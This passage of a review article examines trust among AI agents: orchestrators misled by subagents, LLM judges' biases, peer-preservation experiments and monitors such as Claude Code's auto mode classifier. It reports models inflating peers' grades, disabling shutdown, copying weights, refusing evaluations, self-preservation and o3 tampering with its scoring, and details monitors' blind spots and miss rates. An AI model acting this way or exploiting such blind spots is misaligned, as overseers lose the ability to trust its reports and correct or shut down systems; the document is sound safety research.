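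However, the labels may not explain the whole shift. Each of the 63 versions uses a fixed set of models, so tasks with true labels and tasks with false labels can also differ in which models they use. The paper attributes the shift to the label alone, but its side-by-side examples also change the set of models. A cleaner test would keep the models the same and change only the label.

### More opinions, but not always better decisions

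Consulting all four subagents roughly halved the share of tasks in which the orchestrator accepted an unsafe claim, from 63.8% to 33.5%. But when all four were consulted and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks and determined the outcome in only 25.0%. The dangerous response did not necessarily determine the outcome in the other 75%.

But the share of tasks in which the risk carried through to the outcome fell by only about five percentage points. The extra subagents produced more evidence both for and against the risky response. Three benign subagents can all miss the same danger, and their agreement then makes the risky response look safe.

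When all four had replied and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk carried through in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

The source of a correction also seemed to matter. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a contradiction from a subagent in its own family, compared with 3.3% after one from a subagent in another family. The order of consultation may partly explain this difference, because the orchestrator had consulted the risky subagent first much more often in the same-family cases.

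The harness determined how much the orchestrator got to read. The orchestrator received a safer response in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode and 51.3% under Pi, but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent it asked for. In one OpenClaw run, a subagent inspecting a suspicious package hit a usage limit, and its findings never reached the orchestrator. Meanwhile, another subagent installed the package.

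### Why bad choices can cause little harm

Kimi K2.6 had the worst possible score for captured authority, 100%, and Kimi K3 scored 92.0%. Yet they had the lowest harm scores of the eight orchestrators under OpenCode, at 13.6 and 12.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol captured authority less often, at 48.6%, but had a higher harm score of 20.5.

Captured authority counts only runs in which something contradicted the risky response, while the harm score averages the final state of every run. A system that meets 20 such conflicts in 1,000 runs and gets all of them wrong scores 100% on captured authority and makes 20 bad decisions. A system that meets 200 conflicts in the same number of runs and gets half of them wrong scores 50% but makes 100 bad decisions.

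Contradictions that failed to change the outcome seem fairly rare in TrustFork. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. A bad decision may also do no damage. In one run the orchestrator let a subagent use a destructive cleaning tool, but the workspace held no files of the kind it deletes. The captured-authority figure also leaves out harm that can occur when no subagent objects.

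A low harm score is therefore weak evidence that an orchestrator handles disagreement well. The 72.0% figure is also weak evidence of how often such a system would cause damage in ordinary use, where most subagents have no secret goal.

Both scores also depend on the judgement of a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which read the runs and decided what the evidence contradicted, whose advice the orchestrator followed and how bad the final state was. Mao and colleagues had human experts rescore 96 runs without seeing the model's grades. The model and the experts agreed on captured authority in all but seven runs (92.7%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. This is decent agreement, but seven disagreements matter when captured authority is uncommon. The grading model also saw the same labels as the orchestrator when it scored authority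 and harm. Its instructions told it not to rely on a model's reputation, but the labels could still have influenced its scores.

### Hiding labels, proving them, or checking first

Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with the same orchestrator, Minimax-M3. One replaced the labels with neutral letters and removed model names from the subagents' replies. Another kept the labels and had software confirm that each was genuine. The last blocked any change to files until the subagent had made a fresh, read-only check of the evidence. These were the harm scores, where higher is worse:

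| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proven | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 results (eight measures in each of three harnesses). The orchestrator missed fewer security risks in all three harnesses, but final harm fell only under OpenClaw and rose slightly under the other two.

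Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm in every harness. A genuine label shows only which model is behind a subagent, and that model can still have a harmful goal or have read a planted instruction. Proof may just make the orchestrator more willing to trust the subagent. A2A's signed agent cards could have the same drawback, although they remain useful against impostors.

Checking first improved six of the eight measures under OpenCode and Pi but made six worse under OpenClaw, where few safer responses reached the orchestrator. It also increased the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

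None of the three defences reliably reduced harm. The headline figure in Mao and colleagues' paper measures captured authority, but they do not report captured authority for these tests, so it is unknown whether the defences reduced it.

### Letting the agents vote

In a system with an orchestrator, one misled component can send the work to the wrong agent. *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026) proposes spreading the decision across the agents. Every agent capable of a task has one vote. It can keep the vote, which amounts to offering to do the task, or pass it and any votes it has received to a neighbour in the network. For a single task, the agent with the most votes does the work. The idea comes from liquid democracy, in which people can hand their vote to someone they consider better informed.

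Agents privately signal their competence to their neighbours and report a competence figure to a shared ledger, which works out the winner and the payments. An agent whose vote was necessary to the result earns a share based on how much competence it added to the chain. If an agent with competence 0.6 passes its vote to a neighbour that has signalled 0.7, it can now deliver 0.7 through that neighbour, so it may report up to that figure and earn more by doing so.

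Kesari and Kesari prove that an agent earns at least as much by passing its vote to a neighbour as by keeping it when the neighbour signals more competence than the agent has. The proof assumes that all agents rationally maximise their payments and know their own competence, and that the ledger detects false reports and punishes them heavily enough to deter them. The competence a neighbour signals may differ from its actual competence.

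A dishonest agent can exploit that gap. Suppose an agent with competence 0.6 has two neighbours, an honest one with competence 0.7 and a dishonest one with competence 0.4 that signals 0.9. The agent passes its vote to the dishonest neighbour, along with every vote it has collected from others. If the dishonest neighbour also reports 0.9 to the ledger and the lie goes undetected, the least competent of the three may win the task. If it reports 0.4 to the ledger instead, the payment rule penalises the first agent for delegating to a less competent neighbour. The first agent would have been better off keeping its vote, so the guarantee fails as well.

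Signals between neighbours have no direct effect on payment, and fines deter only agents that want the money. An agent that wants the permissions attached to a task might accept the fine to get them. After bad payments, agents could learn to ignore a neighbour that lies, but Kesari and Kesari did not test a dishonest agent.

Even when agents don't lie, the scheme rewards them for signalling only as much competence as they need to earn something. In one simulated network, an agent with competence 0.9 earned nothing when it signalled 0.6 or less, 0.2 when it signalled 0.7 and 0.1 when it signalled 0.8. Real models also follow the theory imperfectly. GPT-5-mini made the recommended voting choice 81% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 46%.

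On three sets of standard test questions and coding tasks, the voting scheme beat the best single model by 1.9 to 8.3 percentage points. Kesari and Kesari used weaker models because the leading ones ranked almost identically across subjects, which left little to gain from choosing between them. They measured each agent's competence on a separate part of the test data. The gains depend on this information, which agents in an open network could invent.

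## How fairly do AI evaluators grade other agents?

Routers and voting schemes need data on how well each agent performs, and that data often comes from another model's grades. In the invoicing example, the evaluator's score of eight out of ten got the coder's fix accepted and also went into the router's records.

### How a model grades

The invoicing evaluator used direct assessment. The harness gave the model the bug report, the finished change and some instructions, and the model returned a number. In a pairwise comparison, the model reads two outputs and picks the better one. A rubric splits the job into yes-or-no criteria, such as "new invoices carry the customer's local date". The model judges each one, and software adds up the verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes rubrics as increasingly popular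 for testing and training models.

An evaluator can also run ordinary software tests before asking a model to grade the work, which is especially useful for code. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), judging models give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. A test catches such a fault every time, but only if someone has written a test for it.

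Models can also be too harsh. In one case from the same paper, an agent reviewing a contract flagged the right clause as invalid, but the judge failed the agent because its explanation differed from the one in the answer key. The format of the grade also matters, because when the harness requires a score before the reasons, the model writes reasons that support the score it has already given.

### An eight-point error

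Grades influence release decisions and go into routing records. Developers also use them in training, rewarding a model for outputs that another model scores highly. A company could use them to decide which agents to shut down.

Suppose the invoicing company retires any agent whose average score falls below 70. The coder's true score is 62, but the evaluator inflates it by eight points:

62 + 8 = 70

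The inflated score keeps the coder in service. The same inflation would not change the outcome for an agent with a true score of 50, which fails anyway, or 75, which passes anyway. It changes the outcome only for agents with true scores between 62 and 70, which is about 13% of a large group whose true scores are spread evenly from 40 to 100. An evaluator could therefore look accurate on average and still pass every agent that narrowly deserves to fail.

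Random errors can have the same effect if an agent gets several attempts. Suppose the evaluator is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. An agent with a true score of 62 then has about a 5% chance of passing. If it submits equally good work ten times and the errors are independent, its chance of passing at least once is about 43%.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

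Many systems generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the coder writes 100 versions of a fix, with an average true quality of 62. True quality and the evaluator's errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of five points. On average, the winning version scores about 80, but its true quality is about 71. The other nine points are grading error, because a version is most likely to win if it is good and the evaluator also overrates it. With ten versions, the evaluator overrates the winner by about five points on average.

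Selection still helped here, since 71 is better than 62. It helps less when the outputs are nearly equal in quality, because the evaluator's errors then largely determine which one wins. If all 100 versions were worth exactly 62, the evaluator would still give the winner a score of about 75.

Systematic errors are more worrying. If the evaluator overrates tidy comments, a larger search will find code with tidier comments, and training on the scores will teach the coder to produce them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that developers may optimise systems to suit the grading model's biases. It suggests reserving one model family for grading, although models from different families may still share biases because their training data overlap. Some agents have also targeted an automated scorer directly.

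### Do models favour their own work?

Early studies found that models rated their own text above other models' text, but a strong model's text may deserve the higher score. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this possibility on tasks with checkable answers. It found that much of the apparent favouritism reflected better work, though models still tended to prefer their own answers in some cases where those answers were wrong.

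Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that can't answer a question will also struggle to judge answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer simply because it is guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for it. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, of which 6.5 percentage points remained after the correction. Some bias remained, and most of the 16 models were small or are now old.

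A study of newer models also found no general self-preference when the judges didn't know whose work they were grading. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then grade one another's choices. Because the models wrote no text, a judge couldn't favour a familiar writing style. Self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

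The bias returned when the researchers told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. A similar test on research proposals found a smaller effect, about 0.2 points out of ten on the overall score, though the "own" label slightly lowered scores for feasibility. TrustFork's labels affected which subagent an orchestrator believed, and these results suggest that labels can affect grades too.

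### Wrong code that looks right to its author

Pombal and colleagues found a much stronger bias on a task where the right answer was not a matter of taste. They asked 12 models to predict whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and then compared the predictions with the real results. For each judge, they calculated

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures ÷ rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

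GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed tests as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for GPT-oss-120B and about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Qwen 3 235B showed no self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, at 97%, so high overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness in how a model grades its own work.

A stronger model's failures may simply be harder to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped the code by how often all 12 judges had misjudged it. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of the four groups.

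A judge can get a high ratio without recognising or favouring itself, so this result does not necessarily contradict those of Roytburg and Chae and their colleagues. The cause could be a correlated failure, in which the same misunderstanding leads GPT-5 to write faulty code and then to grade it as correct. Sorting by average difficulty would not remove a blind spot that only GPT-5 has. If this is the cause, using a different model as the judge would help, but hiding the author's name would not.

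Self-preference also affects more subjective grades. Pombal and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, which grades medical advice on a 100-point scale. Relative to its usual leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about four or five points too many, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama models showed little or no self-preference. An error of eight points is therefore within the range that current methods can produce, although it is larger than most errors in this test. The correct scores are uncertain, because they came from a majority vote of five of the 12 judges being tested, the largest from each of five model families.

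On a test of following precise instructions, majority votes by five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics or direct assessment.

### Order, length and agreement with experts

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judging models, including the leading ones of April 2026. In pairwise comparisons, they swapped the two answers to test whether order affected the verdict. An unbiased judge should pick the first answer in half of the comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 percentage points away from this, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. A system can reduce this bias by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treating conflicting verdicts as a tie.

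An answer's length had almost no effect on the verdict. The correlation between extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, while studies of models from around 2023 found much larger effects. But Norman and colleagues used only one set of grading instructions, and other instructions could produce a larger effect.

A judge can be very consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it saw the same pair again, yet it had the worst order bias in the study. Running an evaluator several times and averaging its grades would not reveal this kind of error.

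Agreement with human experts depended heavily on the task. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that partly reflect taste, the best judge agreed with experts 85% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because if chance agreement is about one in three, as they assume, 85% agreement gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

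The 85% figure leaves out pairs the experts called a tie. The kappa figure probably includes them, and judges may be poor at recognising ties.

On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, so a company needs to test an evaluator on the kind of work it will grade. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so some of these judges may do better in normal use. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also cites a study in which several small judges from different families matched human ratings better than one large judge.

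### A peer that will be shut down if it fails

Most of these tests do not tell the judge what its grade will lead to. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three judging models with an added statement that their verdicts could lead to retraining, decommissioning or deployment. In 58 of 72 combinations of judge, task and condition, the judge became more lenient or did not change. Where judges became more lenient, the share of responses they flagged as unsafe generally fell by 7% to 30%. Mentioning deployment also tended to make them more lenient, although it could reasonably have made them stricter.

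In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) added a relationship between the judge and the agent it judged. They use "peer-preservation" to mean a model acting to protect another model without being asked. They tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

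Each model played a "critic agent" at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its task was to grade a peer, or to clean up a server that held the peer's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. If the critic did the task faithfully, the peer would be shut down or lose its weights. A follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six scenarios:

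| The critic's task | Faithful work | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the peer's finances | Give the failing grade that the accounts support | Giving a passing grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's outputs | Report an average below the pass mark of 80 or 90 | Reporting an average above it |
| Score the outputs, with access to the shutdown settings | Report the score and leave shutdown enabled | Disabling shutdown |
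| Score the outputs and carry out the shutdown | Do the same whether monitored or not | Sparing the peer more often when unmonitored |
| Move recent files off a server that is about to close | Leave the peer's older weights behind | Copying the weights to another server |
| Delete files to clear a server | Delete the peer's weights with the rest | Copying the weights to another server |

The critic learned about its peer from a memory file, which summarised 47 rounds of trust games unrelated to the task. The file gave a cooperative peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed peer 5.2 and an uncooperative peer 2.1. The critic had no instruction to protect the peer.

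To measure inflated grades, the researchers compared each result with a version that didn't mention shutdown, so a critic that is always generous doesn't count as protecting its peer. In the monitoring scenario, they similarly counted only the difference between monitored and unmonitored runs. They used no baseline for disabling shutdown or copying weights, and counted every case.

All eight models protected their peers in some way. Some of the highest rates came from Google's models when the peer had been cooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the peer's shutdown in 99.7% of runs and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97%. These figures are peaks for particular models and scenarios, not averages. Models also protected uncooperative peers, but less often.

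Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved a chance to appeal. A person can notice a refusal more easily than a false score, but a refusal still prevents the evaluation.

Knowing of a peer also affected how often the critics protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it did not. In a separate experiment, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

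### The follow-up and the replication

The follow-up study repeated the two server scenarios in production harnesses, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GLM 5 in OpenCode. The agents used ordinary command-line tools on real test servers, with 100 runs per scenario and always a cooperative peer. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the peer's weights here too. Copying broke the rules, but in one published transcript the agent disclosed it in its closing report and gave the high trust score as its reason.

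The weight file was fake because a real one would have been too expensive. In 16 runs, agents inspected it closely enough to find it almost entirely empty, and in two of those they also found the script that disguised it. The researchers saw no major change in the agents' behaviour as a result.

An independent team then repeated the original experiments with five of the eight models, using 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer history. It tested only the behaviours for which the original study had found statistically significant effects. In most scenarios, the team confirmed that models protected their peers and did so more after a cooperative history. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same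 setup, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have changed the model behind the service, so the 99.7% figure may no longer describe the model that users get.

The team also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI.

In the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more peer-preservation than larger ones. More reasoning increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so asking an evaluator to reason longer is not a reliable fix.

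### Why would an evaluator protect a peer?

Potter and colleagues do not know the cause. According to Kahn, the possible causes they consider are role-play, patterns from the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models.

Models did not protect AI peers more than human employees, which counts against the most alarming explanation, that they are loyal to other AIs. They may still favour any partner, human or AI, that has treated them well, since they were more protective of partners they had a good history with.

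Aversion to harm fits more of the evidence. It would explain why models protected employees and even uncooperative peers, and why Claude Haiku 4.5 called the task unethical. It could also explain why the judges in *Context Over Content* became more lenient without any history of cooperation, though it fits their leniency about deployment less well. Anthropic's published principles for Claude include a commitment to preserve the weights of retired models. This might teach Claude that deleting a model is bad, but it can't explain the behaviour of other companies' models.

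The scenario text may also prompt the model to role-play. A memory file about trust games is out of place in a server maintenance task, and a model could read it as a hint that the relationship matters to the story. This might explain why finding the fake weight file made little difference. To test the text's effect, the follow-up study includes versions that replace the trust games with ordinary conversations and OpenBrain with real company names. Even if the model is role-playing, its behaviour could still do harm, because a false score affects a release decision in the same way whatever led the model to write it.

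Some of the measured behaviour could come from the setup. In the file-deletion scenario, the original instructions did not forbid backups, and a careful administrator might well save a large, irreplaceable file before wiping a server. The follow-up study tests this by stating that the files are no longer needed, and by replacing the model weights with a customer database. If a model saves the database as often as the weights, it is probably being cautious with valuable files in general. The default prompt also told agents to keep going and that they did not need permission. Another version leaves this out.

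This objection is much weaker for the inflated grades, because the researchers subtracted the inflation that occurred without a shutdown rule. The remaining inflation appeared when the critic knew that a low score would end the peer's service. Overall, the most likely explanation seems to be aversion to harm, strengthened by cues in the scenario. If this is right, a company could reduce the problem by not telling the evaluator the pass mark or what happens to an agent that fails. An evaluator with access to the company's files might still find out, as the critics did by reading the policy documents.

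## How much do monitoring agents catch?

The monitor in the invoicing example blocked the database command before it ran. Other monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted.

A blocking monitor can prevent damage, but it holds up every action it checks, so it has to decide quickly and without knowing what the agent will do next. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards has more time and can see how separate actions fit together, but by then the old invoices may already have changed. Both kinds sometimes let a dangerous action through (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive).

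### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has described in detail, is a blocking monitor that checks both what the agent reads and what it does.

When a tool returns a web page, a file or other output, a probe scans it for text that looks like a prompt injection. If the probe finds any, the agent still reads the material, but the harness adds a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

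A classifier, here a language model with a mostly fixed set of instructions, then decides whether the agent's next action may run. File reads and searches skip this check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can review and undo them. The classifier checks all other actions, including system commands, requests to websites and the creation of subagents. Auto mode also suspends blanket permissions, such as one to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

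The classifier works in two stages. It first chooses immediately whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it rereads the same material and reasons through the case before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower, more expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (by switching off logs, for instance), trusting unknown code or credentials, and skipping reviews on shared systems. The classifier has to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes and runs a script, it has to judge what the script does. It also has to decide whether the user authorised that particular action.

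### What the classifier does not see

The harness shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes everything the agent wrote in prose, because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

It also removes everything the tools returned, because planted instructions arrive in that output. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to an unknown website. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which is reason enough to block it.

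If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it, because it doesn't receive the tool outputs. Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs and found them worse. The classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool outputs. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

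The classifier ignores the agent's reasoning, so an agent can't evade it by keeping bad intentions out of that reasoning. But the classifier would miss an agent whose actions look harmless, even if its reasoning reveals bad intentions. Anthropic therefore regards blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary.

### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 harmless, real tool calls by its own employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

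| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

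The 17% figure comes from only about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. The limit matters because repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets through. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three times would succeed at least once in about 43% of cases. The true figure is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks an action once tends to block it again.

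Letting the agent continue after a block also makes false alarms tolerable. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 250 such actions has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If each false alarm ended the session, most sessions of that length would be abandoned unnecessarily, and few people would use the tool.

### 1,053 people and one dangerous command

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. The obvious one is to have a person approve each action, but people who have to approve a long series of actions stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do pay attention to some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission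 checks switched off.

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

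The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943.

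The gap is so large that auto mode very likely does better than approving commands out of habit. But the testers had nothing at risk, and people might read more carefully if their own customer database were at stake. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is actions that resemble what the user asked for. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands each side blocked in this study, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

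Anthropic built auto mode and ran or commissioned all of these tests, along with several others it published in August 2026. In one test, a model graded real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. It labeled 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

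In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding transcripts. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic never saw, so the improvement probably isn't limited to the attacks it had studied.

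A third company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections on each model, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models without auto mode, so this result is weak evidence about auto mode's effect. In Codex, OpenAI's reviewing agent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% when the agent had full access to 5.83% when the reviewer had to approve its actions. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

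Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they review carefully, and the testers' results suggest they will do so only if they are asked rarely.

### OpenAI's transcript reviews

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews transcripts from the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen, done and written, including its reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes, which is quick for human review but too late to stop a deletion. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI hoped a faster version might eventually check actions before they run.

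In the monitor's first five months, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior like coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own goal. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor also found agents that tried to get around restrictions or upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought these agents were mostly too eager to finish the user's task.

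The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some that they had not. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because employees report only what they notice, and a monitor could catch all of that while missing anything subtle. For this reason, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the number of cheating attempts its own monitor found as a lower bound. Likewise, the absence of top-severity alerts does not show that there were no top-severity incidents.

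By October 2026, OpenAI had added more layers, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals while it runs. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes of this kind built by Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and its probes detect that signal in real time.

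The probes are followed by a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and audits current traffic, which is a better check than staff reports alone. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 overview, lists safeguards that block actions as well as the monitoring.

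### How well can a model audit transcripts?

Hall and Thompson (2026) ran an outside test of this kind of review in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used transcripts that the research group METR had collected from leading models working on its test tasks. METR's human reviewers had already labelled the misconduct in some of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson then asked GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to find the same cases.

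At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. Some of the reward hacking was easy to spot. In one case, which all the auditors flagged, OpenAI's o3 tampered with its own scoring and wrote in its reasoning that every answer would now pass.

The sandbagging figure is a less reliable guide to real agents. In most of these cases, researchers had told the model to sabotage the task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. An agent that decided on its own to underperform might leave fewer or different traces.

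Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more real problems produced more false alarms. OpenTools' summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that count assumes a 5% false-positive rate, about 3% to 4% of the transcripts must have contained misconduct. Ordinary work probably contains much less, so false alarms would outnumber real catches by even more.

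They conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible choice where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate can correct for known error rates:

share with misconduct = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If an auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8% of transcripts, about 4% of all transcripts contain misconduct, although the auditor can't identify exactly which ones. This estimate becomes unreliable when misconduct is rare. If only one transcript in a thousand contained misconduct, the auditor would flag 5.075% of them, and a tiny error in the assumed false-positive rate could affect the estimate more than the misconduct itself.

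### One flag in six

The same problem affects auto mode. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the classifier has its early error rates. It catches 83 of the dangerous actions and misses 17. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Of the roughly 483 actions it flags, 83 are dangerous, or about one in six.

The proportion depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

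| Dangerous actions in 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | About two in three |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | About one in six |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | About one in 50 |

As agents become better behaved, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the monitor is as good as before. In the middle case, the first stage of auto mode alone would produce about 8,500 false alarms, and one flag in every 92 would be real. This is why Anthropic accepts the extra misses that the second stage adds.

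In auto mode, people never see most of these flags, because the agent tries something else. If the monitor sent all 483 flags to a person instead, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 40 hours. The reviewer would spend most of that working week confirming that nothing was wrong, which is how the testers came to approve dangerous commands. The classifier would already have missed 17 of the original 100 dangerous actions, and if the reviewer wrongly dismissed a third of the 83 it flagged, the company would stop only about 55.

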